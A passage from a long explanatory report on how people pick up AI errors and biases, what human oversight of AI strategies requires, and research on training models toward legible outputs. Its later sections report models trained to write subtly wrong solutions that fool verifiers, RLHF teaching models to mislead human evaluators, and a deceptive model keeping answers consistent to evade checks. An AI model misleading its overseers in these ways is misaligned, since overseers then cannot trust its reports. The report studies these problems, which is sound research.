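People made very few errors on most other samples, so they had not become generally careless. They also applied the AI's error to new cases. The third 2023 experiment included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. People who had already used the AI classified 74% of these in the direction of its error, compared with 53% for people who had not used it yet. They had never seen such samples while using the AI, so they had learned something more general than a list of answers.

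The participants may not have adopted a new rule. Vicente and Matute point out that people who had stopped examining the pictures carefully might need time to start again. They doubt that this fully explains the errors, which stayed high in the third experiment and spread to the ambiguous samples. But the tests came immediately after the AI was switched off, so they don't show how long the errors would last.

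Noticing the AI's mistakes did not fully protect people from them. In the third 2023 experiment, 81% of participants said they had detected errors in the AI's recommendations. Practising alone first did not protect people either. The group that started without the AI made errors on 7% of the critical samples, and on 37% once the AI was on.

Warnings may help a little. In the second 2026 experiment, people who had read a general warning made errors on 13% to 14% of the critical samples after the AI was gone, depending on the type of error the AI had made, compared with 24% to 31% for people who had not. In the third experiment, only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning worked, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the evidence from that experiment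 is weak. The warning did not clearly stop people in either experiment from extending the AI's error to ambiguous samples.

These participants were not doctors, and the task was easy enough to do without AI. A later study of medical trainees, *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026), found a similar effect. The trainees reproduced an AI system's systematic error when they worked alone, but were also slightly more accurate on cases where the AI had been right. Working with an AI system can therefore teach people both good and bad habits, and an average score could hide the bad ones.

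Doctors may also pick up an AI system's criteria without trying to. Vicente and Matute describe a case study in which clinicians gradually changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. The study's researchers believe the clinicians had intuitively guessed the model's criteria.

### Small biases that grow

In the tissue experiments, the researchers built the error into the AI. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed that an AI system can also magnify a bias it gets from people and pass it back to them. Their experiments included 1,401 people in total.

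The researchers first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. People's answers were inconsistent, and a network that cannot predict an answer from the faces can still do better by favouring the more common one. When the researchers trained a network on random answers with the same slight tilt towards "more sad", it classified every set as more sad. A network trained on nearly accurate answers with the same tilt had a bias of only 3 percentage points.

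New participants then judged 300 sets, answering each one before seeing the network's answer, so they could not simply copy it. The share they called sad rose from 51% in the first block to 61% in the last. People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no such increase.

Part of the effect came from participants believing that a machine had given the answers. Among participants told that human answers came from an AI, the share called sad rose from 49% to 55%. Among those told that the network's answers came from a person, the share rose from 51% to 55%.

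In a second task, people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. One algorithm overestimated this by about 25 points. In a follow-up in which 50 people worked only with this algorithm, their own estimates shifted by about 5 points in the same direction. An accurate algorithm reduced another 50 people's average error by about 3.6 points. In the main experiment, the accurate and biased algorithms influenced people equally, but people thought the biased one had influenced them less.

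Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, an AI system that makes pictures from written descriptions. White men appeared in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After viewing some of these pictures, people picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32% before. People who viewed abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

These experiments show that people's judgements changed, but not how long the changes lasted. In related experiments, *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* found that simulated AI recommendations shifted decisions towards the bias they contained, whether it reinforced or challenged gender stereotypes. The result held when the researchers doubled the group size. This is evidence that recommendations influence people while they have them, but that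 kind of influence is easier to produce than a lasting change.

Evidence from forecasting is less alarming. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the correlation between the bias patterns of human forecasters and language models fell from 0.87 to −0.28 after ChatGPT's release. It should have risen if forecasters were absorbing the models' errors. The mix of questions may also have changed, so the result does not rule out that forecasters absorbed some errors. But forecasters have more sources of information than the laboratory participants had.

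### When the score leaves something out

In the reward network and sorting experiments, the scores that learners used to choose demonstrators measured everything the researchers wanted people to achieve, but in most real work a score leaves something out. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues) describes selection as the process by which some practices become more common because more people adopt them. If people adopt whatever scores highest, selection favours any strategy that raises the score, even at the expense of something the score doesn't measure.

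Suppose, as an invented example, that a new strategy earns 10 more visible points per use than the usual one. In one use out of five, it also causes a cost of 100 that nobody scores. Its real average effect is

10 − (1/5 × 100) = −10

The strategy looks better by 10 points and is worse by 10. A learner comparing scores would choose it every time.

Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation about choosing demonstrators, about 42% of a large population would end up using the strategy. The average score would then rise by 4.2 points per decision, while the average real result would fall by 4.2. Choosing demonstrators more carefully by score would make this worse.

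A machine is especially likely to find such a strategy if its training rewards only the visible points, because it will try far more options than a person and nothing in its training discourages the hidden downside. A person might reject the strategy at first because it seems wrong. That reluctance would protect them here, although similar reluctance kept people from a better strategy in the reward network.

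### Does learning a strategy reveal its costs?

One reply is that people have to learn a strategy to find out what is wrong with it. Using it unaided lets them see what it leads to and try changing it. If they just accept a machine's answers, they may never know there is a strategy to question.

There is some indirect evidence for this. The programmers who had to fix their own errors did better afterwards on questions about finding errors. In the second 2023 tissue experiment, people's errors on the critical samples fell by about half once they had to work alone. People judging faces without AI lost most of their initial bias with practice, calling 57% of the sets sad in the first block and 52% afterwards.

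Other results suggest that people don't come to understand a strategy just by using it. Errors barely fell in the third tissue experiment, even though the screen showed everything people needed to spot them. The wheel builders together made dozens of attempts without understanding the wheel any better.

Feedback probably matters. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente in which people's later unaided diagnoses depended on how the AI support had worked, particularly on whether they got feedback on each case. They caution that the difference in accuracy might come from a greater willingness to give a certain diagnosis rather than a better ability to tell cases apart.

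None of these studies took a strategy with an unscored loss and compared people who learned it with people who only followed the machine's answers. The reply is most plausible when the loss is frequent and easy to see. In the invented example, a person who could recognise the loss would need 14 uses to have a 95% chance of encountering it. If the loss were instead 10,000 in one use out of 500, the strategy would be just as bad on average, but the same person would need about 1,500 uses.

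## Must overseers be able to learn the strategies they oversee?

Overseers can do much of their work without learning an AI system's strategy. They can check its results, watch for known kinds of failure, or switch it off. But when they have to judge an unfamiliar action before its results are visible, they need to know the strategy at least well enough to predict what it leads to. This answer rests largely on argument, because none of the studies described here compared overseers who had learned a system's strategy with those who had not.

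### What effective oversight involves

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, an overseer can be effective by reliably stopping a system before it does damage, even if they know nothing about its strategy.

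Effective oversight can take three forms, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person overrides bad outputs and trusts good ones so reliably that the person and system together do better than either could alone.

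For monitoring to work, overseers must have the right information, notice what matters in it and interpret it correctly. Knowing the strategy helps mainly with interpretation. For instance, the commentators noticed that move 37 was odd but misinterpreted it.

Overseers also need more than knowledge. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses an account in which they need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise risks, self-control and the right intentions. A person who understands a strategy perfectly can still fail as an overseer if they are exhausted or have no authority to stop the system.

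The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, these systems must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
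- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it, for instance with a stop button that brings it to a safe halt

These requirements do not apply yet. The National Law Review (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists 2 August 2028 as the date for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

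Article 14 does not require overseers to be able to do the system's task, let alone do it the way the system does. But overseers can notice unexpected performance only if they have some idea of what to expect.

### The argument for learnability

The case for requiring strategies that people can learn has three premises:

1. Overseeing a strategy means predicting its effects, spotting departures from it and being able to step in.
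2. A person can do these things only if they know the strategy.
3. A person knows a strategy well enough for this only if they could learn to use it.

If all three are true, nobody can effectively oversee a strategy that people cannot learn.

Research on teamwork supports the first premise. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) builds on a standard theory that divides awareness of a situation into three levels: perceiving what is happening, comprehending it and projecting what will happen next.

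The reward network shows why the second premise is plausible. An overseer who doesn't know the best strategy can perceive a loss of 50 points, but can't comprehend it as a step towards the 400-point links or project the gain. If the machine malfunctioned after its second loss, returned to the lowest level and started collecting 200-point rewards, this overseer would think the machine had recovered from a mistake.

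Now suppose that the machine is working properly and the overseer interrupts it after the second loss. Even if the overseer can return to the lowest level at no cost, the myopic strategy can then earn at most

2 × (−50) + 8 × 200 = 1,500 points.

Stepping in halfway is therefore worse than following either the myopic strategy (2,000 points) or the machine's (2,650) to the end.

Overriding every decision that looks wrong can also make results worse. In an invented example, a system makes 1,000 decisions. Twenty are errors that each lose 10 points, and 80 are good but unfamiliar moves that each earn 5 points more than the usual choice. An overseer who can't tell the two apart and overrides all 100 saves 200 points but gives up 400.

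The third premise is the weakest. An overseer may be able to recognise a strategy and know when it fails without having the speed or accuracy to carry it out, just as a listener can hear a wrong note in a familiar piece without being able to play it. The second premise is not always true either, because people can sometimes judge a result without knowing anything about how the system reached it.

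### Checking a proof that nobody had read

In November 2026, mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no person had read in full. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI model, Claude. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to finish.

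The computer check took about a day. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code called the kernel uses basic axioms of logic to check Lean proofs for gaps. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

People still had to make sure that the computer was checking the right statement. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the checkers used two comparison tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved the hypothesis exactly as Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, already defined it, and not an easier statement. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The checkers therefore needed to understand what the proof established and how the software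 worked, but not the argument itself. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that even Alpöge does not yet understand every part of the argument.

At first, mathematicians learned little from the proof. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Fields Medalist Terence Tao as saying, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did."

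That soon began to change. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that within five days Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, had cut the proof to 76,000 lines, which would take about 21 hours to read at one line a second. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then explained the basic argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct mathematical objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. These requirements can conflict. For example, a whole number divisible by a million must be at least a million in size unless it is zero.

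On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note setting out the proof's core logic, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). AI did much of the work on two longer accounts in ordinary mathematical language, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, which people have not yet fully reviewed. Within two weeks, mathematicians had gone from almost no understanding of the proof to a good outline, but they had not yet worked through all the details.

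An AI system's first explanation can make an idea look much harder to learn than it is. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that OpenAI published a 49-page proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in October. A few weeks later, the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said he had summarised its argument in half a page.

In this case the proof is the answer, and the method behind it is the strategy. Lean can confirm the proof before anyone learns the method. Mathematicians can then study the method for as long as they like, because the theorem does no harm in the meantime. Overseers of a system that treats patients or trades shares don't have that time, because the system can do harm while they study its strategy.

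### When there is no formal test of success

The computer check was possible because experts had already stated exactly what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis must establish. Nobody can state as precisely what makes a treatment right for a patient or a government policy fair. A score can partly substitute for such a statement, but it may omit some harms.

Even in mathematics, a computer can't check everything. Root.cz reports that the company Axiom Math has extended the method behind the Riemann proof to a wider family of functions. The company's proof takes three results from outside Lean's library as axioms. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from these axioms, but people have to check that the axioms match the published theorems.

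Without a formal test, overseers have to weigh arguments and evidence. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people do this in subjects they don't know, using two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI's answers were right 75% of the time.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. The model scored 75% when the researchers asked it the questions directly, so people would have done better by accepting all of those answers.

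In the second experiment, 106 people saw answers from a stronger model, GPT-4, to 48 questions, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also got a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. Those with the list got 73% right and those without it got 74%. Neither group did better than the AI alone. After researching, people were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. This was true even of later participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

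Recchia and colleagues think people took evidence for any part of the AI's argument as a reason to trust its conclusion. Another ten people, who did the research without seeing the AI's answers, averaged 73%, but two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer first does harm, but the result suggests it may discourage some people from working things out for themselves.

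Both models date from 2023, and current ones make fewer mistakes, which makes their answers safer to accept but doesn't make the remaining mistakes easier to spot. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people and an AI model together did better than either alone. Much of the benefit on factual questions probably came from people answering when they knew the answer and accepting the model's answer when they didn't. That benefit shrinks as models learn more of what people know.

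These experiments show that time and a search engine are not enough to make someone a good judge of an unfamiliar subject. No group received training in the subject, so the experiments do not show that learning it would have solved the problem.

### Knowing how a system fails

Overseers can learn how a system fails without learning the strategies it uses to succeed. Faas and colleagues note that some overseers are experts in the system's task, while others are trained to detect AI failures. Gaube and colleagues list several warning signs, including outputs that break a rule of the field, an unusual pattern of outputs, disagreement with a reliable outside measure, and conditions unlike those the system was trained for. An overseer can look for all of these without knowing the system's strategy.

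Recchia and colleagues' first experiment offers some evidence for this. They examined 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the model had been wrong when asked directly. In 20, the model simply gave the right answer this time. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or did both. Catching a contradiction takes no knowledge of law or medicine, but it would not work on a model that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

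In Go, researchers trained a program specifically to beat KataGo. The program found a way to exploit a weakness in how KataGo evaluates some positions where a group of stones forms a ring. KataGo often detects the danger too late to save the group. People studied the program's games, learned the trick and used it to beat superhuman Go programs without a computer's help. They did not have to learn how those programs choose their ordinary moves.

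The trick that beats KataGo is also a machine-discovered strategy, so the example doesn't remove the need for learnability. People had to be able to learn the trick, even though they didn't have to learn KataGo's own strategy. If the only reliable sign of failure were a pattern too complex for people to recognise, they would need a machine to detect it.

The search for a weakness was also unusually easy to set up. Every game ended in a win or a loss, and the researchers could run as many games as they liked without hurting anyone. A flaw that harms one patient in 10,000 several years after treatment would be much harder to find. Overseers also learn little about other weaknesses from finding one.

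### Overseers who redo the work

Knowing how to do a task can lead overseers to redo it. Faas and colleagues held four workshops with a total of 12 psychologists and computer scientists who had graded students' work. The participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's.

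All four groups concluded that this was inefficient. They suggested concentrating on answers the AI seemed most likely to have misgraded, such as unusual ones and those given no points or full points. One participant said it was hard to focus on overseeing because "you don't have much information about the system." When the groups designed their own software, they added features such as confidence scores and highlights showing which parts of an answer had affected the grade. Two groups deliberately left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each grade.

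Although the workshops were small and the researchers did not report how many of the AI's errors people caught, they reveal a problem with checking an AI's work by redoing it. This is slow but useful when the overseer can do the work at least as well as the AI. But when the AI's strategy is better than any the overseer knows, comparing their answers is misleading, because the overseer may count the AI's best decisions as errors.

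Overseers might do better if they learned how the system behaves. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of teaching this. Sixty people each flew a simulated aircraft and directed a second one, flown by a simple AI that followed fixed rules. Each person worked with the AI to identify targets and find out which weapons the hostile ones carried. Beforehand, a third of the participants read a six-page description of the AI, a third had a practice round with it, and a third did neither.

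| Preparation | Average score per round | Quiz on what the AI would do, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,275 | 1.50 |
| Six-page description | 1,287 | 1.85 |
| Practice round with the AI | 1,295 | 1.84 |

Neither the scores nor the quiz results differed significantly between the groups. With 20 people in each, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The groups did play differently, especially in the first two of the four rounds. Identifying weapons meant flying into their range, so it made sense to send the AI's aircraft, which could withstand more damage. People who had read the description or practised with the AI did this more than the others. Those who had read the description often became too cautious and left all the danger to the AI, which kept them from the highest scores. Those who had practised were more willing to let the AI choose its own targets.

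Participants said it was most useful to know how the AI made decisions and what it was good and bad at. Most found the formulas behind its priorities too complex to use during the game. An overseer may therefore need a simplified account of a strategy more than an exact one.

Even so, people were poor at predicting what the AI would do. In one quiz question, participants had to predict whether it would fly to a single target nearby or a cluster further away. Its basic rule was to go to the nearest suitable target. Across the three groups, about half of the participants answered correctly, no better than guessing, although they had just played four rounds with it. If people struggle to predict a system this simple, watching a more complex one at work is unlikely to be enough to oversee it. But the participants' job was to score points as the AI's teammates, not to catch its errors.

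### Which tasks need a learned strategy

Whether overseers need to learn a strategy depends mainly on whether they can check the results before they cause harm and whether they have a safe alternative if they stop the system.

| Oversight task | What the overseer has to know | Must someone learn the system's strategy? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming a result that has a formal test | Exactly what the test establishes | No |
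| Switching off a system that can stop safely at any time | When to stop it | No |
| Catching a known kind of failure | What the failure looks like | No, but people must be able to learn the warning signs |
| Taking over a task from the beginning | Any adequate way of doing it | No |
| Taking over partway through | What the system was doing, and how to finish or back out safely | Usually |
| Overriding an unfamiliar action before its results are known | What the action will probably lead to, and how the alternatives compare | Yes, well enough to predict |
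| Approving a strategy for new conditions | Why it works and when it fails | Yes, unless a safe trial can settle the matter |

Where overseers do need to learn a strategy, they don't have to perform it as well as the machine. Of the levels of learning, stating the rule and its exceptions matters more than using it quickly. A person who could explain why taking early losses in a reward network leads to larger gains later, and in which networks it would not, could oversee the machine even if they made mistakes when playing.

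Not everyone involved in oversight has to learn the strategy. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as work that several people can share. For example, a radiologist might correct one report while a developer looks for a decline in accuracy across thousands. An overseer who doesn't understand an action can refer it to someone who does, provided that person has time to respond. When a decision has to be made within seconds, the person at the controls has to understand the action without help.

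Taking over a task from the beginning requires ordinary human skill, which people may lose if they rely on AI. An organisation that plans to fall back on human methods therefore has to keep people practising them, even if the AI's strategy is better.

If a task requires people to learn the system's strategy and nobody can, an organisation can restrict the system to cases where people can check the results in time or stop it safely. It can also choose a strategy that people can learn, even if that strategy performs somewhat worse.

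## Can AI systems be trained to produce strategies people can follow?

Developers can train an AI system to write solutions that people find easier to check. So far they have shown this only for grade-school mathematics, and the system was less accurate as a result. Researchers have also built strong chess programs whose moves suit a weaker partner, but that partner was another program. None of this work tested whether these methods help people learn strategies.

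If an AI system finds a strong but baffling strategy, its developer can keep the strategy and explain it afterwards, for instance with a tip or a tutor. The system performs as well as before, but the explanation may leave out something important. The developer can instead reward the system during training for strategies that people can follow. This changes the strategy, so the system may do worse even when it works alone.

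There is some reason to expect that training a model to produce strategies people can follow would reduce its performance. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) mentions that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solves a set of puzzle games while planning in an algebraic shorthand it invented. The paper also cites evidence that when training rewards only correct answers, part of the improvement comes from the places where a model's writing differs most from how it wrote before. Forcing the model back to ordinary writing might remove some of that improvement.

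Nobody has a formula for how easily a person can follow something. Researchers have mostly used a weaker AI model in the person's place.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

The best-tested method is the prover-verifier game. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues applied it to school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family with a reward only for correct final answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, tackled the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

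The game adds a "verifier", a model trained with about a thousandth of the computing power of the strong model, or "prover". Each round has three steps:

1. The researchers train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. They instruct the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful role earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly, and the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that it rates highly.
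3. They add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training material for the next round.

A trick that fools the verifier in one round therefore becomes a training example in the next. Both models start over each round, and only the collected solutions carry over.

In the version that worked best, the reward depends on the verifier's score V and the average score V̄ for a batch of solutions to the same problem:

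- V − V̄, if the score is above average and the solution suits the role
- −(V − V̄), if the score is above average but the solution does not suit the role
- −1, if the score is average or lower

In an invented example, four solutions by the helpful prover score 5, 4, 2 and 1, averaging 3. If the top-rated solution is wrong and the next one is right, the rewards are −2, 1, −1 and −1. The wrong solution that the verifier rated highest gets the largest penalty, but a correct solution that the verifier rates low is penalized too.

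Kirchner and colleagues had 75 contractors judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each. They dropped four contractors who did no better than guessing and collected 15,983 judgments. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds of the game. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as those from the model before any of this training, although the trained model solved many more problems. The game therefore avoided the loss of clarity caused by training for correct answers alone.

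The prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover solved 60% of the problems, while the other model solved 80%. OpenAI describes the prover's result as half of the possible improvement. Kirchner and colleagues call the loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

The contractors' task was also much easier than learning a machine-discovered strategy. Most adults already know how to solve grade-school problems, so the contractors only had to recognise familiar steps and spot a wrong one.

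### Chess moves that a weaker partner can follow

Chess players who copy a strong program's move often can't follow it up. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) tried to build programs that avoid this problem. They paired these programs with Maia, a weaker program trained to imitate human players, mostly using a version that plays at about the 20th percentile of players on the website Lichess.

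They used two forms of team chess. In the tag-team version, a coin flip before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it, and the partners cannot consult. In "hand and brain", the strong partner (the brain) names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner (the hand) chooses a move with a piece of that type. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he plays the brain with a weaker partner, he often picks a worse option that suits the partner better.

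The researchers built three kinds of program:

- One adds a search to Maia, so it explores the continuations that Maia expects.
- One looks two turns ahead and picks the move with the best average chance of winning, given who might play next.
- One is Leela, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design, with further training on team games alongside Maia.

The two-turn program shows the idea most clearly. In an invented example, a brilliant move gives the team an 80% chance of winning if the strong partner continues and 40% if the weak one does. A quieter move gives 70% with the strong partner and 65% with the weak one. The coin makes both cases equally likely, so the brilliant move averages 60% and the quieter move 67.5%, and the program chooses the quieter move.

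All three programs beat teams led by Leela in both versions of the game. The two-turn program did best in the tag-team games, scoring 66.5% with draws counted as half a win. On its own, it scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess.

The two-turn program's advantage came from its weak partner, which played better than Leela's partner did. On average, each of the partner's moves lowered the team's chance of winning by 3.37 percentage points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. The program's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, with an average loss of 1.37 points compared with 1.16.

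Some of that gap came from hindering the opponents rather than from being easy to follow. The two-turn program also set traps for the weak player on the other team, which increased that player's average loss on the next move by about 1.4 points. The version of Leela with extra training gave its partner no detectable immediate help. In hand and brain, the most successful program led its own partner into slightly worse moves and seems to have won partly by making the opponents' next moves harder. A team's score is therefore an unreliable measure of how well the weaker partner can follow.

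### What later work found about the cost

West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) applied the tag-team method to language models in *Tandem Training for Language Models*. A strong and a weak model wrote each solution together, with a coin flip at every new word to decide which one continued. The researchers reinforced the strong model's behaviour when the joint answer was correct.

At first the strong model used a special notation for arithmetic in 99% of its answers, while the weak model did not use it. After 20 updates the notation had disappeared. The strong model's accuracy when working alone fell from 39% to 33%, still above the weak model's 24%. The same training without a partner left the notation in place but also reduced accuracy, from 40% to 34%, so the partner may not have caused the fall in accuracy. Dropping a notation is still a small change compared with choosing a more understandable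 strategy.

Jiao and colleagues used harder competition problems and a more modern training method. Their weak partner was a frozen copy of the strong model from before training. The resulting model did about as well as one trained in the standard way when working alone. They then had each model take turns with the weak partner, one reasoning step at a time, and counted a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. The tandem-trained model kept 99.8% of its solo score, compared with 94.3% for the standard one.

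Kim and Lee trained one model to get the right answer and another to rewrite its solution in a form that a verifier could check, without changing the answer. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested this split as a way to avoid the loss of accuracy that comes from training a single model to do both.

| Method | Strong system without this training | With it | Tested on people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier game | 80% of problems | 60% | Yes, as checkers |
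| Two-turn chess program | 50% (Leela against an equal) | 14% against Leela | No |
| Tandem training, 2025 | 39% of problems | 33% | No |
| Tandem training, 2026 | About equal | About equal | No |
| Separate solver and translator | 57.0% of problems | 56.9% | No |

In the same test, Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary prover-verifier game reached only 22.3%. They acknowledge that part of this gap may have arisen because the prover in that game had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

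A translator, which rewrites a solver's output, suits problems where the result is an answer. It can replace a convoluted proof with a clear one, and a student can learn from it even if the solver reached the answer differently. In chess or medicine, the strategy consists of the actions themselves, so rewriting the explanation does not make the next action easier to carry out.

Evidence from existing models also suggests that the trade-off between accuracy and legibility isn't fixed. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested how often weaker models could reach the right answer when given part of a stronger model's reasoning, using 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models. More accurate models tended to help less (reported correlation −0.39). However, the correlation between the models' overall ranks for accuracy and helpfulness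 is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance with 12 models. The most accurate model ranked 11th for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the next most accurate, ranked first.

Current training does little to encourage such helpfulness. Developers use reward models to judge answers during training, but Roytburg and colleagues found that, among correct solutions, the scores from three reward models were almost unrelated to this helpfulness.

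### Models that teach their users

A system could also adapt its explanations to each person. Kim and colleagues call this "agentic interpretability". By their definition, a model takes the initiative in helping a person understand it over several turns of conversation, and works out what that person knows. The person in turn comes to understand better how the model works. The model does more than answer questions because the learner may not know what to ask.

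One suggested test is whether the person can predict the model's judgment on new examples. In chess, that could mean deciding whether an unfamiliar position involves a concept the model has taught. When researchers cannot check the concept directly, they could measure whether the person's results, such as their chess rating, improve.

Later work has tested only parts of the proposal. The closest is research on teaching language models new words. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* covers seven simple concepts and some more complex ones. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes how researchers taught a model a new word that made it answer in one sentence. When asked for a synonym, the model gave "lack". Requests for "a lack answer" produced much shorter replies, but a person would be unlikely to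 guess why.

These experiments tested what models learned from people's words, but in teaching, people have to learn from the model. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) uses a similar name for statistical models that AI agents can interpret easily, and leaves the question of human readers to future studies. The earlier experiment, in which 118 people worked out solutions with a language model, did not test whether a model teaches better when it keeps track of what the user knows.

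### Can a weaker model stand in for a person?

What is easy for a model weaker than the strong system may still differ from what is easy for a person, and this difference can matter a lot. Hamade and colleagues paired their chess programs with a weakened version of Stockfish that played at Maia's level but in a very different style. Programs designed for one of these partners lost when paired with the other.

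The size of the model standing in for the human also matters. Kirchner and colleagues got unstable training and poor solutions when the verifier was a tenth as large as usual, and accurate but hard-to-read solutions when it was as large as the prover. Jiao and colleagues' partner started out as similar to the strong model as possible, so its success is weak evidence of how a human partner would do. They also warn that a partner can succeed by correcting errors or solving part of the problem on its own, without understanding what came before.

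People can also make mistakes that the theory behind these games doesn't account for. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person may misjudge even a prescribed check.

When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model against a small verifier in place of people, the training also helped human checkers. Researchers can also choose a stand-in that behaves more like people. When Hamade and colleagues used imitations of 23 individual Lichess players, a two-turn program designed for a typical player of similar strength won significantly more than half the points with 18 of them. Kim and colleagues recommend language models as a quick, cheap substitute for people during development, with real people as the final test.

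Even a perfect imitation of a person would have another weakness as a training partner if it never learned. The weak partners in tandem training are frozen, so training favours what they can already follow. Suppose a machine in the reward network had a frozen partner as reluctant to take losses as people usually are. If the partner took over after the second loss and returned to the lowest level, the pair would do worse than if they had never taken a loss. With enough such handovers, training could steer the machine away from the better strategy, even though people can learn it. A partner that learned between games would be a better test of learnability.

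### Clear or merely persuasive?

A system rewarded for seeming clear can also earn that reward by becoming more persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training with an imperfect reward taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. When the reward depended on whether answers were actually correct, evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose much less. But the explanations of factual answers were then generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

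Kirchner and colleagues propose rewarding clarity and correctness together and training the verifier against deliberate attempts to fool it. When they rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, human accuracy did not improve significantly. That result comes from a flawed pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it.

This protection depends on knowing the right answers during training, and people may not know them yet for a new medical treatment or a long-term policy. The method also produces a model that is good at writing subtle errors. In the same pilot, people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. Developers can use such a model to train checkers, but its solutions also show that a clear style can hide a mistake.

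A teaching model raises the same concern because it learns what its user finds convincing. Kim and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, questioning a model while researchers alter its internal workings, since a deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers observe.

### Retention after this kind of training

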